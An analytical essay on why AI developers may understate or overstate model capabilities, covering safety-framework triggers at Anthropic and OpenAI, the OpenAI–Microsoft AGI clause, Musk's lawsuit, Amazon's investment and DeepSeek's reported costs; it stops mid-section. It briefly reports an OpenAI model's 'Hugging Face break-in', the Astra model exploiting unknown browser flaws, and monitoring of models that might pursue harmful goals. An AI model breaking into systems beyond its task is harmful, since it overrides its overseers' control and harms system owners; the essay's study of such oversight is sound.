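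By 2026 Anthropic also had tests that were too easy. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of the company's autonomy tests. A full score cannot show how much more a model could do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Staff then have to rely more on opinion, which the company's interests can influence more easily than a score.

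In August 2026, OpenAI was assessing Astra, a model that could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a harder version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A company that wanted to understate its model's capabilities could have dismissed the perfect score as contaminated and done no further testing.

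### When the tests leave doubt

Suppose tests leave a 20% chance that a model has reached a capability trigger. A developer that adds safeguards only when a model has probably reached the trigger won't add them, while one that adds them unless tests put the chance below 5% will. The two can act differently even if both describe the test results honestly, because they have different rules for handling uncertainty.

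Developers have resolved such doubts in both directions.

| Date | Model | Decision | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger biological and security safeguards | Anthropic could not rule out the danger |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | OpenAI had no definitive evidence of the danger |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | OpenAI could not rule out the danger |
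| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the trigger for automated AI research | Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to be confident |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Astra had broken into well-protected software in tests |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Below the trigger for novel weapons | Anthropic had "some uncertainty" |

Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 in May 2025 is strong evidence that developers do not always look for a finding of low risk. ASL-3 is a set of safeguards that includes classifiers (programs that block requests for help with weapons) and tighter security for model weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the Anthropic adviser who led the later rewrite of the policy, explains that Anthropic felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised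 trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The safeguards required work from many departments, and customers complained when the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks to guard against a danger it had not established.

A finding of high capability does not guarantee that the safeguards work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its platforms for human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A software setting had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself and found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations its staff reviewed.

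OpenAI took a similar approach to ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. In July 2025 it treated the system as having High capability in biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It had announced a month earlier that its models were approaching this level, so it had prepared safeguards before it had to decide how to classify the system.

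On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

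One of the trigger's two conditions requires a model to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. In the expert assessments OpenAI describes, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI could have argued that two targets were not "many", but it chose the higher rating.

The Critical rating contributed to considerable delays and extra compute use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. These delays also followed the Hugging Face break-in by another OpenAI model, so the Critical rating accounts for only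 part of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A Critical rating is also evidence to customers that a model is powerful, which may have offset some of these disadvantages.

Anthropic has sometimes added a safeguard without declaring that a model had reached the trigger for it. In February 2026 it found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its trigger for automating AI research, but admitted that this finding required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Reaching the trigger would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it was reducing the risk that its models pursued harmful goals. Finding the model below the trigger saved Anthropic little work, because it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models and published one for Opus 4.6.

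It is harder to tell whether Anthropic was cautious enough about Claude Fable 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards of the previous model, Fable 5. It reported "some uncertainty", which could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of error, and these would justify different decisions. Anthropic was much firmer about Claude Opus 5, which it described as "not close" to substituting for its researchers.

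According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, although no capability trigger in the policy required it to.

In the precautionary cases, the developer had the safeguards ready or could prepare them within weeks. These cases are good evidence that companies will accept moderate burdens when they are unsure, but weaker evidence about what a company would do if finding a high level of capability meant stopping development for a year or more.

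### Rewording the trigger

A developer can also avoid a finding of high capability by changing the trigger. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its trigger for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. Reaching that level had required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, but under the new policy it only prompted further tests. Anthropic said that it had set the original trigger before it understood the threat well, and that the ability did not justify those safeguards.

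In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures may suit the problem better, but a model could no longer trigger the framework's safeguards by being highly persuasive. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

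Anthropic's 2026 change to its trigger for novel weapons probably affected a finding more directly. The Next Web reports that the old trigger covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. The new one, introduced in May, covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help to the relevant people but did not meet the new trigger. Under the old wording, the possibility of significant help might have been enough to meet the trigger.

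Anthropic said it changed the wording to better describe the threat it was worried about. If a shortage of experts is what prevents attacks, a model that only speeds up experts' work may add little danger. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only one route to a weapon.

Anthropic probably gained little from the change. Under the current policy, reaching the trigger commits the company to extending ASL-3-strength safeguards to more uses and advising policymakers, but does not automatically lead to a pause. The wording would have mattered far more under the earlier policy. Anthropic also openly reported the "significant" help, so an attentive reader could see what the new trigger left out.

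In July 2026 Anthropic revised its trigger for automated AI research. A model now reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and more efficient methods each contribute a threefold gain in a year, which makes a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' progress in one:

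9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic added that the trigger does not apply when AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without these tools, but the tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because the same progress would take two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9). But overall progress is no faster than before, so the model has not reached the trigger.

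The company says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a constant rate of progress is not evidence of that. This makes sense, but the finding now also depends on how fast progress would normally be, which nobody can observe. An employee who wanted a low finding could attribute more of the acceleration to extra staff or chips.

thezvi expects developers to change or ignore a trigger when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act with caution when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. This would make the frameworks more sensible in individual cases, but less useful to outsiders who want to know in advance what a company will do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too. The company announced plans to combine its safeguards across training and release,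 so the revision could make the framework stricter.

A developer can also make it easier to report that a model has dangerous capabilities by loosening the safeguards that such a finding would require. On 14 May 2025, just over a week before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic stated that the security standard did not need to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main threat was misuse by many ordinary users. The change made it easier for Anthropic to comply with its own policy, and therefore to admit that a model might be dangerous.

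### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53's rule against misleading statements about safety frameworks. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against harmful actions by the model itself, and argued that OpenAI had released the model without them.

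OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber abilities with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability and was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI knew about the ambiguity before the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had concluded that High cyber abilities would "probably" require safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI used a model widely in-house. But OpenAI's interpretation made the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which it could not measure well. When it published the framework, it listed long-range autonomy among the areas for which it was still developing tests.

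OpenAI rated the model High for cyber capability without definitive evidence, so it had not understated the model's abilities. The dispute was about what that rating required. A company can rate a model cautiously and still avoid part of the resulting burden by interpreting the required safeguards narrowly.

Legal enforcement could also give developers a reason to make vaguer promises in their frameworks, if regulators can fine them for breaking precise ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its broader internal rules.

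### Dropping the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid finding that its models had reached certain high capability levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. For the most dangerous levels, people generally understood adequate safeguards to mean protecting models against state-backed attackers.

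The Anthropic adviser saw no plausible way to achieve such security within two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching those levels in that time. The adviser felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". This is unusually direct evidence of a motive to understate, because it comes from someone who worked on the risk assessments. The adviser believes Anthropic made no unreasonable decisions as a result, but that judgement deserves less weight, because the adviser shared responsibility for the work and was defending a new policy.

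Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the general commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw little sense in making unilateral promises while competitors raced ahead. An adviser also argued that staff would find it easier to write honest Risk Reports if certain conclusions did not carry excessive consequences.

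The change greatly reduces the burden that Anthropic can avoid by finding that a model's capabilities are low, so it should weaken the motive to understate them. The adviser's account supports this, as does the fact that Anthropic was willing to activate ASL-3, which it could achieve, but felt pressure over levels it couldn't reach.

The Risk Report of August 2026 is also consistent with the argument. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and corrected its February assessment upward as well. According to The Next Web, senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. But the report also followed several security incidents across the industry, which gave Anthropic other reasons to be more cautious, and it is unclear from this report alone what Anthropic would have written under the old policy.

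Under Version 3.4, Anthropic still has some reasons to prefer a finding of low capability. It calls a model "highly capable" if the model reaches the trigger for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both conditions depend on information about competitors that Anthropic may not have, so the duty to delay will apply less often than the old commitment did.

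Anthropic must also arrange an external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. The company decides whether the model is highly capable, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are important. A company that wanted to avoid a critical review would therefore have a small reason to conclude that its model was not highly capable.

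In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers regard the change in policy as a broken commitment, and that some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards but still relies on reporting about itself. The old policy promised a strong response if the company found that a model had high capabilities, which discouraged it from reaching that finding. The new policy reduces that disincentive, but candid reports protect people only if someone acts on them.

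### Developers' tests and outside tests

If developers regularly understated dangerous abilities, outside testers should find the models more capable than the developers describe. The best-documented comparison concerns Claude Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material.

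METR found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the limited choice of answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which made the model look slightly weaker. Anthropic had also overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

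METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. But METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low. The outside tests showed that Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion from weak evidence, and they revealed no hidden ability. Anthropic's method could have produced the same reassuring answer for a more dangerous model.

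Such reviews are still too rare to show how often developers' findings are too low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review of any Risk Report, but it did not demand one for the August 2026 report. OpenAI promised to let government agencies and safety organisations it had selected test Astra. A developer that picks its reviewers can avoid the most sceptical ones, although Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires the trust to approve the choice.

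Anthropic also tried an internal check on the August report. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to company messages, documents and code, and asked it to look for omissions and misleading statements. The review described the section it examined as largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticism and accepted it as fair. Mythos 5 is not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic trained it, but it had access to records that outside testers rarely see.

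External tests can score a model lower or higher than the developer's own tests do. External testers often have less time, and they may receive a version of the model with safeguards that block the dangerous tasks they want to measure. A fair comparison needs the same version, the same tools and a similar number of attempts. Even then, auditors can have trouble finding hidden abilities.

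## Contracts that depend on artificial general intelligence: OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most human work better than people do. The contract term that set this condition became known as the AGI clause. Finding that a model has reached a trigger in a safety framework mainly burdens a developer, whereas declaring AGI could also have benefited OpenAI by freeing it from some of its obligations to Microsoft.

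### The 2019 terms

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company. It therefore planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

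OpenAI later explained on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, and that such a system was excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms (quoted in CryptoSlate, *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*). On this description, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models, so it would have lost little at first if the new system was only slightly better than the last licensed model. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a broader clause, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void.

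OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract used almost the same words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from the trial where the contract became public. But OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the deal described a more capable system, one that could reach world-expert level in a field and master more fields than any one person. A system that did most jobs better than an ordinary employee, though none as well as the best specialists, would meet the charter's definition but not the announcement's.

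Even the charter's definition leaves the board considerable discretion over what counts as AGI. Suppose an AI system outperforms humans at 70% of computer-based work, measured by value, and at no physical work. If computer-based work makes up 60% of all work by value, the system outperforms humans at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of all work, which is less than half, so it is not AGI. If the board counted only computer-based work, the figure would be 70% and the system might qualify. The board could reach either answer without misreporting any test results, much as a developer can calculate two defensible totals for training compute.

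### The $100 billion test

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2023. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies defined AGI in terms of profit. As Willison recounts, OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI had capped these investors' returns, which totaled about $100 billion.

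Microsoft had a similar figure in its own plans. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) cites planning documents from early 2023, disclosed in court, that set a target of $92 billion, about seven times what Microsoft had invested. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the test was meant to let Microsoft earn most of its return before it lost access to anything, though the documents reported so far do not confirm this.

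A profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. A fairly ordinary model with a billion paying users could pass it, while a highly capable one that cost too much to run could fail. The test also lets OpenAI deny having AGI by citing its losses, even while admitting that a model is extraordinary, whereas under the charter's definition it would have had to play down what its models could do.

The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI might have tried to declare AGI on the basis of a forecast. The published excerpt does not make clear whether a new system that OpenAI expected to earn $10 billion a year for ten years would count as AGI on the first day or only after the tenth year. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI, because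 it could not look for a better deal with Amazon or Google.

### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. It could lose up to $10 billion in funding if it did not finish the change by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft was worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Windows Central noted that Microsoft could sue over a bad-faith declaration, but a court case might have taken years.

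OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's licence would be exclusive until AGI. Microsoft also received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

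The panel would have acted only if OpenAI declared AGI. It could therefore have blocked a premature declaration, which was Microsoft's worry, but it could not have corrected a late one. If OpenAI had not wanted to acknowledge AGI, it could have said nothing, like a developer that never notifies a regulator. The companies did not publish the panel's membership or the definition it would apply. In February 2026 they stated only that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would judge AGI by autonomy and economic work or by a profit forecast.

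Microsoft was better placed than the public to notice if OpenAI understated its capabilities, because Microsoft's research rights included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. But Microsoft gained from a late declaration of AGI, so it had little reason to report an understatement.

The agreement also allowed Microsoft, for the first time, to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to compute limits. OpenAI described these limits as "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, but did not publish a number or a method for counting compute.

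These limits could give Microsoft a reason to understate its training compute. If one of its runs was slightly above the limit, Microsoft would benefit from leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model, while OpenAI would want to count both. Microsoft could also argue that the model did not use OpenAI's IP. That dispute might be harder to settle than an operation count, because the two companies have shared code and methods for years.

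### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that the talks began because OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. The immediate reason for the new deal therefore had little to do with AGI. Willison, The Verge and The Decoder all concluded that the AGI clause was gone, which is almost certainly right for the revenue share. But OpenAI's announcement does not mention the expert panel, the research methods or the compute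 limits on Microsoft, and parts of those terms may survive in the unpublished contract.

| Terms | What a declaration would mean for OpenAI | What it would mean for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Could keep the new system for itself, but might lose Microsoft's money and computers | Loses rights to the new system, and possibly to more |
| Reported 2023 profit test | As in 2019, but only once its systems could earn about $100 billion | As in 2019, but only once a large return is within reach |
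| October 2025, if the panel agrees | Stops sharing revenue and research methods, and escapes exclusivity | Loses those benefits but keeps models and products until 2032, and is free of the compute limits |
| April 2026 | No effect on the revenue share or the licence to models and products | No effect on the revenue share or the licence to models and products |

### Who wanted an early declaration

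The revenue share gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early under the October 2025 terms. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft paid OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. In a hypothetical year when OpenAI's revenue was $40 billion and Microsoft's sales of the models were $10 billion, OpenAI would have paid $8 billion and received $2 billion. If verification of AGI ended both payments, OpenAI would have saved $6 billion for each year earlier that it happened.

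Microsoft would have lost the same $6 billion, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI. If the saving raised OpenAI's value by $6 billion, Microsoft's stake would have gained about $1.6 billion, leaving a net loss of about $4.4 billion. Microsoft therefore still wanted a late declaration, but less strongly than it would have without the shares.

Under the earlier terms, OpenAI had much more to lose. It depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft had little reason to keep paying for a technology it could no longer use. Even the possibility of a declaration could reduce what Microsoft was willing to invest. Suppose a licence would earn an investor $1 billion a year for ten years, but at the start of each year there was a 20% chance that a declaration would end it for good. The expected earnings would be

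0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^10 ≈ $3.6 billion

instead of $10 billion. OpenAI would have to accept less money for the same licence or persuade the investor that AGI was further away.

OpenAI considered giving up the clause for this reason. In late 2024 the Financial Times reported talks about letting Microsoft keep investing and using OpenAI's technology after AGI. According to The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would have "picked a different structure" if it had expected to need such large investments.

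OpenAI could therefore want to seem far from AGI at one time and close to it at another. When it was asking Microsoft for money, it helped if Microsoft thought AGI was distant. When it wanted better terms, the threat of an early declaration gave it bargaining power, even if it never carried out the threat. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* considered it obvious that OpenAI had an incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible and that Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. This account fits the 2025 negotiations well but leaves out how much OpenAI had needed Microsoft earlier.

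### Elon Musk's argument

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and left in 2018. In February 2024 he sued the company in a California court, alleging among other things that it had reason to deny having AGI. His argument went roughly like this:

1. Microsoft's licence covers only technology short of AGI.
2. OpenAI's board decides whether a system is AGI.
3. Microsoft would lose access to any system that the board found to be AGI.
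4. The board has served the interests of Altman and Microsoft since November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, reinstated him within days and lost most of its members.
5. The board therefore has every reason to put off a finding of AGI.

Musk also claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already AGI and therefore that Microsoft had no right to it. He cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had described GPT-4 in 2023 as an early but incomplete form of AGI.

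OpenAI had described the limits of the licence and the board's power to decide, so that part of Musk's argument is sound. Microsoft's control over the board is more doubtful, because Microsoft had only a non-voting seat, which it gave up in July 2024. Directors who knew how much OpenAI needed Microsoft's computers might still have hesitated to upset the company. But Musk ignores what OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI. If the board had simply served Microsoft, Microsoft would not have needed to worry in 2025 that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

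The argument also establishes only that the board had a motive to delay a finding of AGI. OpenAI could still have honestly believed that it had not built AGI. To show that OpenAI had understated its capabilities, Musk also needed his claim that GPT-4 was AGI, but the evidence for it was weak. The researchers he relied on had called the model an incomplete version of AGI, and it could not work for long without human help, so it was hardly "highly autonomous".

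OpenAI answered along these lines in an internal memo that reached the press within days. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that GPT-4 was not AGI because, although it could do small tasks in many jobs, people still did vastly more of the economy's work. This was a good answer under the charter's definition, but it would have been less convincing if OpenAI had also published the definition in its then-current contract with Microsoft. The public did not learn of the reported profit test in that contract until that December.

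Musk withdrew the case in June 2024 and brought a new one in federal court in August. OpenAI (2025) responded with counterclaims that focused on his motives, alleging that he had left because the other founders refused to give him control or merge OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. Even if true, this has no bearing on whether the board had a motive to deny AGI. The same document describes AGI simply as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy or economic value. That was probably just shorthand, but read literally it is much easier to meet than the charter's definition.

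The three-week trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year time limit, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

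The verdict therefore does not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI or whether the board had avoided the question. The documents the trial brought out, including the 2019 contract, are more useful. They support Musk's account of how AGI was tied to Microsoft's rights, but those reported so far do not show anyone at OpenAI concluding that a model was AGI and then denying it.

### Amazon's $35 billion

A contract can also reward a company for claiming AGI. In February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, of which $35 billion would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock market listing. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) reported that the companies were still negotiating.

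Amazon and OpenAI signed two days later, and the published contract confirms only part of the report. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) required Amazon to buy all its remaining shares if OpenAI was going public. It also required the purchase within five business days of notice from OpenAI that a "Mandatory Funding Event" had occurred, but the definition of that event is blacked out. Amazon's separate summary referred to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", which could involve AGI but could equally involve revenue or the delivery of a product.

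Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that AGI was not involved, but the remark does not rule out a contract under which Amazon had to pay when AGI was reached, because such a contract would not stop at that point. Altman was describing contracts like Microsoft's, in which a partner loses something when AGI is reached.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have gained less than $35 billion by claiming to have reached it, because Amazon would receive shares in return. Amazon could also buy those shares at the agreed price whenever it wanted. If that price was $100 a share and the shares were worth $150, Amazon would buy them without any milestone. If they were worth only $80, Amazon would prefer to wait, and OpenAI would gain by forcing the sale, since Amazon would pay $35 billion for shares worth $28 billion. OpenAI would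 therefore have gained most from a false claim of AGI when investors had lost confidence in the company, which is also when they would have been least likely to believe the claim.

Amazon had paid the full amount by 31 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that after the initial $15 billion, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. The $13.7 billion was probably voluntary, because a milestone would normally have obliged Amazon to buy everything at once, though the contract allowed partial purchases if the law prevented a full one. The last payment could have been voluntary or required by a milestone, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI had secretly told Amazon it had reached AGI.

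### The incentive that remains

Since April 2026, OpenAI can no longer reduce its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI, and Microsoft no longer needs a late declaration to keep its access to models and products. The remaining terms depend mainly on dates and revenue. OpenAI might benefit from holding back a strong model that was nearly finished when Microsoft's licence expired in 2032, but it would lose sales in the meantime.

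Both companies also gain if investors think highly of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed in October 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, owned 26%. The foundation will receive significantly more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Neither owner has an obvious financial reason to want OpenAI's models to look weaker than they are, apart from avoiding regulatory and political costs, as any developer might want to.

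Two smaller incentives may remain if the April amendment left the relevant parts of the 2025 agreement in place. OpenAI would have a reason to claim high capabilities, because it could stop sharing its confidential research methods before 2030 if it declared AGI and the panel agreed. Microsoft could still gain from a low compute count, but only for a model that used OpenAI's IP and was far larger than the leading models of 2025.

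## Export controls and low reported training costs

A Chinese developer may want to report less hardware than it has because US export controls ban the sale of some of the best AI chips to Chinese companies. A low figure can also make the developer look more efficient. Either motive could explain the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024.

### What a developer risks by naming its chips

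Since October 2022, American exporters have needed a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the same computing power as an H100 but slower links to other chips. A year later, the US restricted the H800 too. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips also need a licence. There were no known reports that the US had granted one, according to Unemployment Labs' November 2026 study, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

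American officials would find it hard to fine a Chinese company that does no business in the United States, but they can cut off its chip supply. If a developer publishes the type and number of its chips, investigators may be able to work out which reseller or foreign data centre provided them. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* that the US shut down routes for smuggling chips to China and that the price of renting chips in Asia then fell. In late November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the US would tighten its controls if restricted chips had reached China (Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

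DeepSeek could also face sanctions itself. A panel of US agencies approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before supplying them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Public proof that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips would make further delay harder to defend.

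The law was less clear for chips outside China. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports officials' worries that Chinese companies had bought Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that guidance from 31 May 2026 confirmed that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is, but that officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed them without one. A developer that thought its purchase was lawful might still have kept quiet about it to avoid drawing attention to the loophole.

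Chinese companies have another reason to stay silent about their hardware, because Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, cite a report that the authorities urged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after repeated failures. DeepSeek later gave Huawei several weeks to prepare for its V4 model while shutting out Nvidia, according to Intelligibberish's *DeepSeek Shuts Out Nvidia from V4 Model, Gives Huawei Weeks-Long Head Start* (2026). This pressure affects which chips a company mentions more than how many, since Beijing would presumably welcome a large Huawei cluster.

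### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the cost from GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

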